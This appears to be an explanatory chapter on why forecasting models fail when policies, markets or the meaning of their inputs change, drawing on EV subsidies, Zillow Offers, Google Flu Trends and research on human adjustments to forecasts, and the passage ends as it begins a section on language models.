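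The deadline and the maximum value of the credit were public on the day of the signing. A forecaster could also have looked at Germany, which ended its purchase subsidies in late 2023. Sales there fell by more than half in the following month, according to UA.News' *US electric vehicle market share rises to 6.1%* (2026), which retells a TechCrunch article. Germany was a good guide to US sales in October but a poor one to the recovery, because German sales had returned to near-record levels by August 2026 and US sales had not.

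The rule itself was still not entirely clear in July. On 21 August, the IRS explained that a buyer "acquired" a vehicle by signing a binding contract and making a payment, which could be a small deposit. Buyers who did this by the deadline could take delivery later and still claim the credit, so part of the rush might appear in the sales figures for October or later.

Nobody could be sure how carmakers would set their prices, either. Kelley Blue Book (2025) reported that some extended their own $7,500 discounts, but Cox Automotive's *EV Market Monitor October 2025* (2025) found that the average discount across the market fell to its lowest level of the year and the average price rose by 1.6%. The fall in sales also varied widely by brand. Tesla's sales fell by 35% from September to October, whereas Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Global EV sales remain up YTD at 23%* (2025) gives falls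 of 77% for Hyundai and 97% for Subaru. A Subaru forecaster who knew the exact market-wide fall would still have expected well over ten times the company's actual sales.

A year later, the lasting effect is still uncertain. Cox Automotive estimates that Americans bought about 1.31 million electric vehicles in the four quarters before the rush and 0.96 million in the four after the deadline, a fall of 27%. Sales during the rush were about 100,000 higher than in the same quarter of 2024. If all of those extra sales were brought forward from the following year, the underlying fall was about 19%. Both figures are much smaller than the 49% drop in October.

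Neither isolates the credit's effect, because other conditions changed as well. *For the US EV Market, a More Turbulent Road Lies Ahead* (World Resources Institute, 2026) reports that the government froze funding for a national charging network for months. In 2026, a war in the Middle East also raised fuel prices, which made electric cars more attractive. An analyst in July 2025 could not have estimated the war's effect from any earlier subsidy reform.

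## How changes in markets and behaviour escape a model

Competitors rarely announce price cuts in advance, and customers change their habits without telling anyone, whereas governments usually publish laws before they take effect. Sometimes the forecaster's own decisions cause the changes in the market or in customers' behaviour.

### A competitor or supplier changes its terms

The heat-pump retailer's model estimates that each 100 off the usual price adds 20 sales a week. Suppose this figure depends on a competitor about which the model has no data. Throughout the training period, the competitor immediately matched every discount. Sales actually follow

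sales = 1,000 + 35·d − 15·k

where d is the retailer's discount and k is the competitor's, both in hundreds. While the competitor matches every discount, k equals d and the formula becomes 1,000 + 20·d, which is the relationship in the retailer's model.

Then the competitor gets a new owner, who stops matching. A discount of 300 now brings the retailer 1,105 sales instead of the 1,060 it forecast. Later the competitor cuts its own price by 600 while the retailer charges its usual price. Sales fall to 910, but the forecast is still 1,000. Customers' tastes have not changed, but the price effect in the model came partly from the competitor's old pricing rule. The Lucas critique therefore applies to competitors as well as to governments.

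The CUSUM would need about nine weeks of sales figures to detect this error of 90, but a salesperson who walked past the competitor's window would see the cause the same day.

Suppliers can cause similar errors. If the manufacturer starts limiting the retailer to 800 heat pumps a week, the retailer cannot keep selling more than that once its stock runs out. The purchasing department will have a letter about the limit, but the model's inputs don't include it.

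### The forecaster's own offers select the cases

Suppose a company makes offers on 300 houses, each worth $300,000, and always offers what its model estimates. Of the estimates, 100 are $20,000 too low, 100 are exact and 100 are $20,000 too high. The owners know what their houses are worth, so they refuse all the low offers, accept half of the exact ones and accept all the high ones. Because of this effect, which economists call *adverse selection*, the company overpays by an average of $13,333 on the 150 houses it buys, even though the average error of its 300 estimates is zero.

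The table adds two variations. In one, a manager adds $15,000 to every offer. In the other, every house loses $10,000 in value but the model's estimates stay the same.

| Situation | Houses bought | Average overpayment | Total overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original offers | 150 | $13,333 | $2 million |
| Manager adds $15,000 | 200 | $25,000 | $5 million |
| Values fall by $10,000 | 200 | $20,000 | $4 million |

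When house values fall, the company buys more houses, and each one is a worse purchase. The share of owners who accept its offers rises from 50% to 67%, and the company learns this immediately, months before it resells any of the houses. A sudden rise in acceptances is therefore a useful early warning. But the manager's increase in offers raises acceptances by the same amount, so a company that raises its offers in a weakening market could easily attribute all the extra purchases to its own decision.

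### An input keeps its name but changes its meaning

Suppose the retailer adds the number of online quote requests to its model. In the training data, 2,000 people a week asked for a quote and half of them bought a heat pump, so the model forecasts one sale for every two requests. Then a web designer adds a button that offers every visitor a free quote. Requests rise to 3,000, but the extra 1,000 people are only curious and don't buy. The model forecasts 1,500 sales, but the retailer still makes 1,000.

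Every number in the column is correct. An input monitor would detect the 50% rise in requests but not the reason for it, as with the online shop's page visits. To learn the reason, the retailer has to ask the web designer.

### Zillow's explanation for its losses

The US property website Zillow began buying houses in 2018 through a business called Zillow Offers. It made owners cash offers, lightly renovated the houses and resold them. Zillow (2021) told investors in its earnings call of 2 November 2021 that the business had depended on forecasting house prices three to six months ahead. The company had aimed to stay, on average, within 2% of breaking even.

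On the same day, Zillow (2021) announced that it was closing the business. It reduced the recorded value of its houses by about $304 million because it had bought them for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240–265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on houses it had agreed to buy but did not yet own. In the third quarter, it had bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public's *Zillow will stop buying and renovating homes*, so the number it owned grew by more than 6,600.

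The $304 million was based on a forecast. Zillow had compared the cost of each house with its estimated selling price minus selling costs. Most of the houses it bought that quarter were still unsold, so the company reported the problem using new forecasts, before it had the resale prices that would show how wrong the old ones were.

Chief executive Rich Barton blamed the closure mainly on the difficulty of forecasting prices. Zillow had made an average profit of 5.8% per house in the second quarter and expected a loss of 5–7% in the fourth, before interest. The shareholder letter, quoted by WRAL TechWire, mentioned the pandemic, a temporary freeze in the housing market and then an unprecedented rise in prices. Barton told investors it would be naive to assume such disruptions would not happen again.

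Zillow's chief financial officer, Allen Parker, said that in the first half of 2021 house prices rose faster than the company's models forecast, and that after a strong first quarter it decided to buy houses faster. By his account, prices rose much more slowly in the second half, and Zillow ended up with houses that had cost more than it could expect to sell them for.

Part of this explanation must be right. Parker and Putzier (2021) report in *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*, a Wall Street Journal article, that Zillow's first-quarter profits on resales were more than twice what it had expected. Overpaying for houses cannot produce unexpectedly high profits, so the models were already wrong in the spring, but in the opposite direction.

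### Raised offers, delayed repairs and selective sellers

Parker and Putzier also interviewed current and former employees, who described a second cause. In the spring, Zillow was well behind its target for purchases and losing ground to its largest competitor, Opendoor. Managers responded with a plan called Project Ketchup, under which Zillow offered more than its algorithm and pricing analysts recommended. One automatic addition could raise an offer by up to 7%. Analysts found that the system routinely overrode their recommendations, and some employees complained that Zillow was paying too much. Bloomberg's *Zillow’s Zeal to Outbid for Homes Backfires in Flipping Fumble* likewise reports that the company changed its algorithms to make higher offers.

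Shareholders make similar claims in a lawsuit, summarised in court orders that Zillow (2026) attached to a petition to the US Supreme Court. They allege that Zillow attributed its extra purchases to better pricing models and strong demand when the real cause was these additions, known as *overlays*, which correct a model's output across a whole group of cases. Zillow argued on appeal that it had not revealed its use of manual overlays until later in November 2021, which appears to concede that it used them. Whether it misled investors is still in dispute. The Supreme Court refused to hear the company's appeal on 5 October 2026, according to its docket for *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026). Real Estate News' *Heavy-hitters back Zillow’s SCOTUS petition in securities case* (2026) gives a trial date of 13 September 2027.

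The two explanations are compatible, because the overlays may have been a response to the model's errors. Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed* describes the complaint's allegation that Zillow missed its purchase targets because its algorithms underestimated how fast prices were rising. Sellers had little reason to accept offers based on forecasts that were too low. Houses were reselling at a profit of almost 6%, so an overlay of about that size might have been a reasonable correction in the spring. It would have become an error once price growth slowed, unless someone removed it.

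Between the second and fourth quarters, the expected result per house worsened by about 12 percentage points, from a profit of 5.8% to a loss of about 6%. If the overlays never exceeded 7% in total, as alleged in the complaint, they account for at most about 7 of those points. By this rough calculation, the remaining 5 or more must have other causes, and the slowdown in prices is the obvious candidate.

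Delayed repairs were probably another. When Zillow stopped buying houses in October, two weeks before it announced the closure, it cited a backlog of renovations and shortages of labour and supplies. The shareholders allege that Zillow made the shortage worse by paying contractors less and giving them smaller jobs, which led many to turn down its work. A backlog adds to the cost of holding houses and makes the original price forecast less useful. If a house due to go on sale in September wasn't ready until December, Zillow needed a forecast for December, when the market is usually weaker.

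Adverse selection may have added to the losses. Only about 10% of serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer sold to it. Bill Wheaton, a housing economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Michigan Public that owners know their houses' hidden faults and that those who sell to such companies have houses that are hard to sell. A GeekWire commentary said that Zillow could test its pricing algorithm on past sales and that its public house-price estimates were reportedly about 96% accurate nationally. Such tests cover sellers in general, not just those who would have accepted an offer from Zillow.

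Neither Wheaton nor the commentary estimates how much selection cost the company. Zillow could have checked for selection by tracking the houses whose owners refused its offers. If those houses later sold for more than Zillow had offered, while the ones it bought sold for less than it had forecast, selection would be a likely cause of the shortfall.

### What competing house buyers did

Some evidence of a slowdown was available outside Zillow. Kahn (2021), in *Zillow’s house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*, cites a Bank of America analysis of houses priced between $250,000 and $500,000. The number sold in May 2021 was 48% higher than a year earlier, but by the autumn annual growth had fallen to about 3%. The slowdown was probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the pandemic had depressed sales in May 2020, which inflated the growth rate a year later. The figures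 also count houses sold, whereas Zillow needed to forecast prices, which were still rising.

Competitors' behaviour is more persuasive evidence. Parker and Putzier report an analysis of Phoenix by Mike DelPrete, a property-technology strategist at the University of Colorado Boulder. Zillow's median purchase price there rose from $351,000 in May to $475,000 in September. By then, competing buyers had begun buying fewer houses and offering less for them, while Zillow was paying $65,000 more than the median house price. Zillow may have been buying larger or better houses, so it did not necessarily overpay by $65,000. But the competitors' cutbacks suggest that a company buying in the same market could recognise the slowdown in time to respond.

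The competitors did not necessarily have better forecasting models. They may have cut back sooner simply because they had no purchase target to catch up with. Opendoor said its model could respond to changes in prices, and Offerpad, another house buyer, credited its local networks with keeping it up to date, but these were the companies' own claims. Both had record revenue in the third quarter but made a net loss.

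| When in 2021 | Signal | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | Resale profits more than twice what Zillow expected | Zillow |
| From May | Slower growth in the number of houses sold | Anyone following sales data |
| After Zillow raised its offers | Employees' complaints about overpaying | Zillow's staff and managers |
| Third quarter | Zillow buying three houses for each one it sold | Zillow |
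| By September | Competitors buying less and offering less in Phoenix | Anyone tracking their purchases |
| September | Record number of Zillow listings, at the lowest markups since November 2018 | Anyone comparing asking prices with purchase prices |
| 31 October | Two-thirds of sampled listings below the price Zillow had paid | Readers of a report by the investment bank KeyBanc |

The September listings figure comes from a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Zillow Home-Flipping Algorithm Outbid Buyers, Now Faces Selling Houses At a Loss*. These signals are easier to pick out now than they were at the time, and outside analysts did not publish most of them until the autumn. In the lawsuit, Zillow argues that press and analyst reports had already quantified its forecasting difficulties seven times, but the appeals court found evidence that the overpayments were not widely known before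 the KeyBanc report.

Zillow had more information than any outsider. According to the employees, people at the company whose job was to check the prices warned that it was overpaying. An analyst would need Zillow's record of each purchase to work out how much each cause contributed to the loss, including the model's original estimate, any overlay, the date the house went on sale and the price it sold for.

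### Google Flu Trends

Zillow had to wait months for the resale prices that would show whether its forecasts were right, but Google could check the estimates from Google Flu Trends after about two weeks. The service used internet searches to estimate the share of visits to US doctors that were for flu-like illness. Its estimates were available before the official figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which, according to BuzzFeed News' *What If Google Can't Predict Flu Outbreaks?*, had a reporting delay of two weeks.

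Ginsberg and colleagues described the original method in *Nature* in 2009. They looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 official data points. With so many terms, some were bound to match by coincidence, especially terms that people search for mainly in winter. The developers noticed that searches about high-school basketball rose and fell with flu, and removed such terms by hand.

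Google Flu Trends completely missed the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic, which spread outside the usual season. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) called this version of the model "part flu detector, part winter detector". The pandemic exposed this flaw, which had been in the model from the start because flu and winter had come together in ordinary years and the data could not separate them. Google updated the model in 2009 and then left it mostly unchanged until October 2013.

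The updated version's flu estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013. They exceeded the official level by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season and, according to Lazer, by 130% at the peak of the following winter.

Google could have detected these overestimates long before *Nature* reported them in February 2013. Even if all eight exceptions had fallen in the first 30 weeks, 22 of those 30 estimates would have been too high. If errors were independent and equally likely to be high or low, a result that lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. The official figures for all 30 weeks should have been available by early April 2012, ten months before the report. The errors were autocorrelated, which makes long runs of errors in one direction more likely by chance, but an average excess of more than 50% in the 2011–12 season would have been hard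 to dismiss.

Google could also have reduced the error without knowing its cause. Suppose recent comparisons show that the estimates are 50% too high, and the latest estimate is that 6% of doctor visits are for flu-like illness. Dividing by 1.5 gives a corrected estimate of 4%. Lazer and colleagues tested a more sophisticated correction that combined Google's estimates with older official figures, the time of year and the model's recent errors. Its average error was 52% smaller than that of Google Flu Trends alone, compared with 36% smaller for a model that used only older official figures and the time of year.

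The failure was therefore largely detectable, but Google did not correct it. Adding the search data to the official figures still improved the estimates.

### Why flu searches may have changed their meaning

The most common explanation for the overestimates was alarming press coverage of flu in the winter of 2012–13. If healthy people read about flu and searched for it, the same number of searches would correspond to fewer patients. Lazer and colleagues accept that this may have contributed, but note that the overestimates had begun more than a year earlier. They add that the 2009 version had still worked during earlier scares over bird flu and swine flu. This evidence is weaker because the bird-flu scare of 2005–06 came before Google built that version, so its estimates for that period could only have been made in hindsight.

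They consider changes to Google's own search engine a more likely cause. In June 2011, Google reported that its results now suggested additional search terms, which could lead someone looking up flu to search for treatments as well. In February 2012, it reported that searches for symptoms such as fever now returned possible diagnoses, which might prompt people to look up the difference between a cold and flu. Both changes would produce more searches without more illness, an effect similar to that of the retailer's free-quote button.

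The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold correlated closely with the model's errors, and the first change came two months before the long run of overestimates. But Google never published the 45 search terms in the model, so Lazer and colleagues could not check whether the affected searches were among them. They also had only national search data, while Google had built the model from regional data. Google made 86 changes to its search engine in June and July 2012 alone, so some were likely to coincide with the errors by chance.

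| When | Signal | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Official figures showing a pandemic that the model missed | Google and the CDC |
| June 2011 and February 2012 | Changes to search suggestions and results | Google's engineers in advance; the public after Google reported them |
| From late 2011 | Estimates persistently above the official figures | Anyone comparing the two, after about two weeks |
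| Winter 2012–13 | Heavy press coverage of flu | Everyone |
| February 2013 | Report that estimates were more than double the official figures | Readers of *Nature* |

The engineers who changed the search page and the team behind Google Flu Trends worked for the same company. If the search changes caused the inflated estimates, the engineers could have warned the team before the first one was produced. The team could detect the error from the official figures only afterwards.

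Google changed the Flu Trends model again in October 2013. Live Science's *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short* reports that a preliminary analysis by Lazer and colleagues in March 2014 suggested the change had not solved the problem.

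## What people know that the model does not

In the 1950s the US psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. From facts such as his age and academic field, it gives a 90% chance that he will go. A sensible person who learned that he had just broken his leg would predict that he will stay at home, but the formula would still give 90% because its inputs have not changed.

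The argument for overriding the formula is that events like a broken leg are rare but easy to interpret. The training data may not contain one, but people know without data that a leg in a plaster cast will probably keep someone from going out for the evening. The end of the subsidy is the same kind of event for the heat-pump retailer's model.

Meehl also warned that people see broken legs too often. Suppose that the professor goes to the cinema on 90% of ordinary evenings, and that on 20 other evenings he has a decisive reason to stay at home. An observer who overrides the formula on those 20 evenings gets 20 more predictions right. But if the observer also overrides it on ordinary evenings, because the professor looks tired or it is raining, nine out of ten of those overrides turn a correct prediction into a wrong one, and one in ten does the reverse. Each override on an ordinary evening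 therefore reduces the number of correct predictions by 0.8 on average, so 25 of them cancel the gain.

### Testing for information the model lacks

Comparing a person's accuracy with a model's does not settle whether the person knows something extra. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, show why with an example. The outcome is

Y = X + U + noise

The model has only X, while the expert observes both X and U. The expert uses them crudely, noting only whether each is above or below zero, and is also inconsistent:

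Ŷ = sign(X) + sign(U) + noise

The model can be far more accurate than the expert because it uses the exact value of X. But the expert's forecasts still contain information about U, which no model trained on X alone can supply.

Their test therefore starts from the hypothesis that the expert adds nothing. In symbols this is Y ⊥ Ŷ | X, which means that among cases with the same inputs, the expert's forecast does not help to predict the outcome. The procedure has four steps:

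1. Find pairs of cases with the same model inputs, or nearly the same.
2. In each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two forecasts. Leave the outcomes where they are.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000, and calculate the expert's total error in each shuffled version of the data.
4. Count how often a shuffled version has a smaller error than the real data, with ties split at random. That share is the p-value.

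If the expert knows nothing beyond the model's inputs, either forecast could equally well have belonged to either case, so shuffling the forecasts does not change their accuracy on average. If the real forecasts are more accurate than almost every shuffled version, the expert had other information.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, uses nine facts about each patient, including blood pressure and pulse. The researchers treated a doctor's decision to hospitalise a patient as a forecast of an adverse outcome: needing urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or returning within 30 days of being sent home.

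| Rule | Patients hospitalised | Correct decisions | Patients with adverse outcomes whom the rule hospitalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Hospitalise if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Hospitalise if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The doctors made fewer correct decisions than either rule, although few hospitals would adopt the last rule, which sends home 27% of the patients who go on to have an adverse outcome.

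The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. In 44 pairs, the doctors had hospitalised only one patient and only one patient had an adverse outcome. In 42 of those 44, the hospitalised patient was the one who had the adverse outcome. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine facts, each pair would have had a 50% chance of matching this way, and the chance of 42 or more matches would have been less than one in ten billion. Doctors can ask about blood thinners, for example, which make bleeding worse and which the score leaves out.

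The result is strong evidence that the doctors had extra information, but it does not measure how useful that information was. The 44 pairs are a small part of the 1,000. A model that included each patient's medication might also capture some of what the doctors knew.

The test has another weakness when a forecast leads to a decision that changes the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, replacing the expert's forecast with the adviser's intervention. An intervention that helped all students equally would predict their results even if the advisers had chosen the students at random, so the paper treats a link between interventions and later results as necessary for expert targeting but not as proof of it.

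The heat-pump retailer has few weeks with identical inputs, but Alur and colleagues note that an analyst can use the model's forecast in place of the inputs. A simple version is a regression on the weeks in which someone changed the forecast:

outcome − baseline = α + β × adjustment + error

The *baseline forecast* is the model's forecast before people adjust it using their judgement. If β is 0, the adjustments contain no information that the baseline lacks. If β is 1, they are the right size on average. If β is 0.5, they contain useful information but are twice as large as they should be. A negative α means that sales tend to fall short even after allowing for this overreaction.

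### Adjustments in four companies

Companies often adjust forecasts, so there is plenty of evidence on how well they do it. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. Three of the companies made drugs, food and cleaning products and forecast monthly, and the fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly. Their earlier version, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives many of the details.

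At each company, software first produced a baseline forecast, mostly by extrapolating past sales. Staff from departments such as sales, marketing and production then met to discuss it and could adjust it for a promotion, a price change or the weather. The researchers recorded the baseline, the final forecast and the outcome for the next month or week. The three manufacturers adjusted 63%, 92% and 61% of their forecasts. The retailer adjusted only 14% in one product group and 8% in the other, probably because its four forecasters had to make more than 26,000 forecasts each week.

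On average, adjustments improved accuracy at the manufacturers and reduced it at the retailer. Their effect depended heavily on whether they raised or lowered the forecast. The table shows errors as percentages of actual sales.

| Forecasts | Mean error before | Mean error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
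| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Lowering forecasts improved accuracy everywhere. When the manufacturers raised forecasts, the median error fell but the mean error rose, because a few of the increases produced very large errors.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, found that when the retailer's staff raised a forecast, they were often choosing how much stock to hold. This explains increases that otherwise look absurd. If the software forecast sales of 500, staff might enter 550 so that the shop would rarely run out, and they called this number a forecast too. It was unfair to score it as one, but colleagues who read it as expected sales would have been misled.

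The way the researchers measured errors may also explain part of the contrast between raising and lowering forecasts. A forecast of 200 when sales are 100 is a 100% error, but a forecast of 100 when sales are 200 is a 50% error. Mean percentage errors therefore penalize increases more heavily than cuts. The share of adjustments in the right direction does not have this problem. The next table splits adjustments at the median size.

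| Forecasts | Smaller changes in the right direction | Larger changes in the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, raised | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, lowered | 77% | 82% |

Cuts to forecasts still did better than increases, and large changes did better than small ones. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that people make large changes only when they have good information, because senior managers will notice if one goes wrong.

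An adjustment can also look good because the software's forecast was poor. When the retailer's staff lowered forecasts, the mean error fell from 40.9% to 28.5%, but repeating the previous week's sales would have given an error of 24.5%. The staff may have been correcting for bad software more than adding knowledge of the market. The manufacturers' downward adjustments are more convincing evidence of such knowledge, because the error after adjustment was 26.6%, compared with 41.4% from repeating the previous month's sales.

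More recent evidence is less encouraging. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products. Cuts to forecasts usually helped, particularly large ones, while increases were again more likely to do harm. There was only weak evidence that forecasters made effective use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and they appeared to respond to irrelevant cues instead.

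This is a serious objection to routine adjustment, but a weaker one to overriding a model when a subsidy ends, because an average over thousands of ordinary product forecasts includes few such events.

People sometimes know that past data are a poor guide to future demand. Hewage, Rostami-Tabar and colleagues (2025) studied clinics in Côte d'Ivoire in *A Novel Hybrid Approach to Contraceptive Demand Forecasting*. Officials at the US aid agency USAID told them that local planners often change a system's forecasts because they know that a clinic ran out of a product, which makes recorded use lower than demand, or that a product is being discontinued. The researchers propose a statistical method for combining planners' single-number forecasts with a model's range of possible outcomes, so that the planners' knowledge shifts the whole range.

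### Why adjustments go wrong

Optimism is the most visible fault in the four companies. Of the forecasts that the manufacturers raised, 34% should have been lowered and another 32% were raised too far. Timing does not seem to explain the wrong-way increases. If a promotion had simply worked a month later than expected, the next adjustment should usually have been right, but 43% of the increases that followed a wrong-way adjustment were also in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin attribute this to optimism, fed by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing.

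People also explain movements that are only chance. Fildes and Goodwin repeat an example from the writer Nassim Taleb. On the day in December 2003 when Saddam Hussein's capture was reported, US government bond prices rose, and Bloomberg News gave the capture as the reason. Half an hour later prices fell, and Bloomberg gave the same reason. Forecasters who can explain every small movement in a sales graph will find a reason to adjust almost any forecast. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, and accept the later ones unchanged when they are tired.

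Feedback does not always stop people from making harmful adjustments. The 2006 paper cites an experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept making them even when a screen showed that the changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

Double counting is harder to spot. The sales and marketing departments may each report the same promotion, and staff may then add the two effects together in a meeting. None of the four companies estimated the effect of each piece of information separately, which would have exposed the double counting. People can also count something that the model already includes. Suppose the retailer's staff subtract 300 from every forecast after the subsidy ends. When the first low sales figures reach the model, its forecast drops, say to 900. The right adjustment is now −200, which gives 700. If the staff keep subtracting 300, they forecast 600 and order too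 few heat pumps, and the error grows as the model's forecast falls closer to 700.

Finally, a forecast may serve some purpose other than accuracy. The 2006 paper also cites a study of product managers at a multinational company, in which 92% of forecasters thought office politics influenced their forecasts. Zillow's managers raised offers when the company was behind its target for purchases. At the retailer in the four-company study, past sales and errors explained about three quarters of the variation in the errors of raised forecasts. One would expect errors that predictable if staff kept adding a safety margin to their forecasts.

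### Knowing the direction and knowing the size

The heat-pump retailer's sales staff may be certain that sales will fall in week 1 without having any idea by how much. That is still useful. If g is the change that the baseline needs and a is the adjustment, the adjusted forecast is closer to the outcome whenever

|g − a| < |g|

This holds if a has the same sign as g and is less than twice g's size. The retailer's baseline is 300 too high, so any cut of less than 600 improves it.

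The figures from the manufacturers fit this. When they correctly raised a forecast but not by enough, the mean error fell by 16 percentage points. The error rose much more when they raised a forecast they should have lowered (44 points) than when they raised one too far (8 points).

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that people are biased towards naive advice-weighting, which means averaging their own prediction with the algorithm's and keeping the same weights whether or not they have valuable information of their own. Suppose a buyer always gives the model 70% of the weight. After the subsidy ends, the model forecasts 1,000 and the buyer expects 700, so the average is 910. If the buyer is right, this removes only 90 of the 300 units of error. In an ordinary week the buyer has no extra information, so 30% is too much weight for the buyer's own prediction.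 The buyer would do better to use the model's forecast unchanged in ordinary weeks and rely mostly on inside information when there is some.

The size of a change is often easier to estimate from records than from experience in the shop. Fildes and Goodwin describe software that shows a forecaster similar past promotions and their effects. None of the four companies kept records in a form that allowed this, and each treated every event as unique. For the subsidy, the sales staff could supply the date and direction of the change, and an analyst could estimate its size from the earlier subsidy cut, which suggested a fall of 240.

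### Asking only for what the model lacks

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares two ways a company can ask its staff for input to a forecasting algorithm. The company can ask for a complete forecast, which it then feeds into the algorithm, or ask how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it does not use.

The second question works better because people are inconsistent. Suppose a sales manager estimates normal weekly sales with a standard error of 60 and the effect of the subsidy with a standard error of 50. If these errors are independent, the manager's complete forecast has a standard error of √(60² + 50²), or about 78. If the manager states only the effect, the model estimates normal sales from years of records, which removes the manager's error of 60. The paper proves that the advantage grows with people's random errors in using the data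 that the algorithm already has, and vanishes if people are perfectly consistent. Experiments with students and online workers supported the theory, but they took place under controlled conditions and the participants had no sales targets to meet.

The question also makes double counting less likely, as long as staff know what the model includes. A salesperson who doesn't know that temperature is an input will add to the forecast for a cold week.

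Companies can also require forecasters to give a reason for each adjustment, and many believe they already do. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% claimed to record the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. Three had software with a notes field, but the forecasters could not use their notes to explain past changes. Fildes and colleagues expect that making people choose a reason from a list would discourage adjustments based on unreliable information, but their data could not test this.

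They tested several other remedies, setting them up on the earlier part of each company's data and scoring them on the later part. The table gives mean percentage errors for the later part.

| Forecasts | Baseline | As adjusted | Every change halved | Smaller half of changes ignored | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 32.3% | 42.5% | 38.1% | 45.1% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 52.6% | 29.8% | 49.3% | 36.0% | 28.6% |
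| Retailer, raised | 30.3% | 47.7% | 38.5% | 47.3% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, lowered | 35.2% | 23.6% | 27.8% | 27.0% | 18.9% |

Halving every change moderates the excessive increases but also shrinks the good cuts. Ignoring small changes gave a higher mean error in three rows out of four and barely changed the other. Many small cuts were in the right direction but too small. Ignoring small changes did reduce the median error for increases. It would also save time, since the drug company alone was spending about 80 person-hours a month on review meetings.

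The last column comes from a regression much like the test for extra information:

forecast = λ₁ × baseline + λ₂ × adjustment

For example, if λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 0.4, an increase of 200 becomes an increase of 80. Of the remedies, reweighting had the lowest mean error in all four rows. In the 2025 analysis, correcting adjusted forecasts for bias also improved them.

For the manufacturers' increases, however, the reweighted forecasts had about the same mean error as the baseline, so on this measure collecting the increases brought little benefit. Some of the gains elsewhere may come from correcting the baseline, because λ₁ can differ from 1. Fildes and colleagues also warn that automatic corrections may lead forecasters to put in less effort, or to exaggerate their adjustments in anticipation.

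Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if the manufacturers had forbidden staff to raise forecasts, adjustments would have improved the mean error by over 20 percentage points instead of 3.6. The larger figure appears to be an average over only the adjustments that lowered forecasts. The improvement is about 9 points when averaged over all 7,405 adjustments, as the 3.6 is. Fildes and Goodwin call a ban unrealistic for most companies, since sales sometimes rise for reasons that only the staff know about.

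### Scoring each adjustment against the baseline

If a company has kept the baseline, it can calculate the gain from each adjustment once the outcome arrives:

gain = |outcome − baseline| − |outcome − adjusted forecast|

Suppose the heat-pump retailer has recorded four adjustments. The week 1 forecast uses the estimate from the earlier subsidy cut. A nervous manager has lowered the week 2 forecast by 400.

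| Week | Stated reason | Baseline | Adjusted | Outcome | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | Showroom felt busy | 1,000 | 1,050 | 970 | −50 |
| −5 | Few phone calls | 1,000 | 980 | 1,010 | −20 |
| 1 | Subsidy ends | 1,000 | 760 | 700 | +240 |
| 2 | Subsidy ends | 1,000 | 600 | 700 | +200 |

The two adjustments for the subsidy gained an average of 220 heat pumps a week, even though one was much too large, while the two hunches lost an average of 35. The overall average gain of about 93 is therefore weak support for letting everyone go on adjusting.

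Four rows are weak evidence. Weeks 1 and 2 count as one success because both depended on knowing about the same law, and the hunches may have been unlucky. Adding or subtracting 50 at random raises the root-mean-square error from 80 to about 94, but the retailer would need to score about 80 such changes to have an 80% chance of detecting the harm at the 5% level. Broken legs are too rare to provide 80 examples, so the retailer has to judge those adjustments mainly by whether the stated reason was true and whether the model lacked that information.

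The comparison must also use the same weeks for both forecasts. At the manufacturers, upward adjustments raised the mean error. But the forecasts left unadjusted had a mean error of 60.5%, far higher than the adjusted ones, so a manager who compared those two groups would wrongly conclude that adjusting greatly reduces error.

Limited stock can also distort the score. If the retailer had ordered only 600 heat pumps for week 2 and had no others in stock, it would have sold 600, and the manager's forecast would have been scored as perfect, with a gain of 400.

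## Language models that read the context

Collecting what staff know takes time, and staff can only report what they have heard, so researchers are testing whether a language model can do part of the work. A *language model* is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and can answer questions about a news article or a company note. It becomes an *agent* when it is connected to tools, such as a search engine or a calendar, and can choose which to use.

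### How the design works

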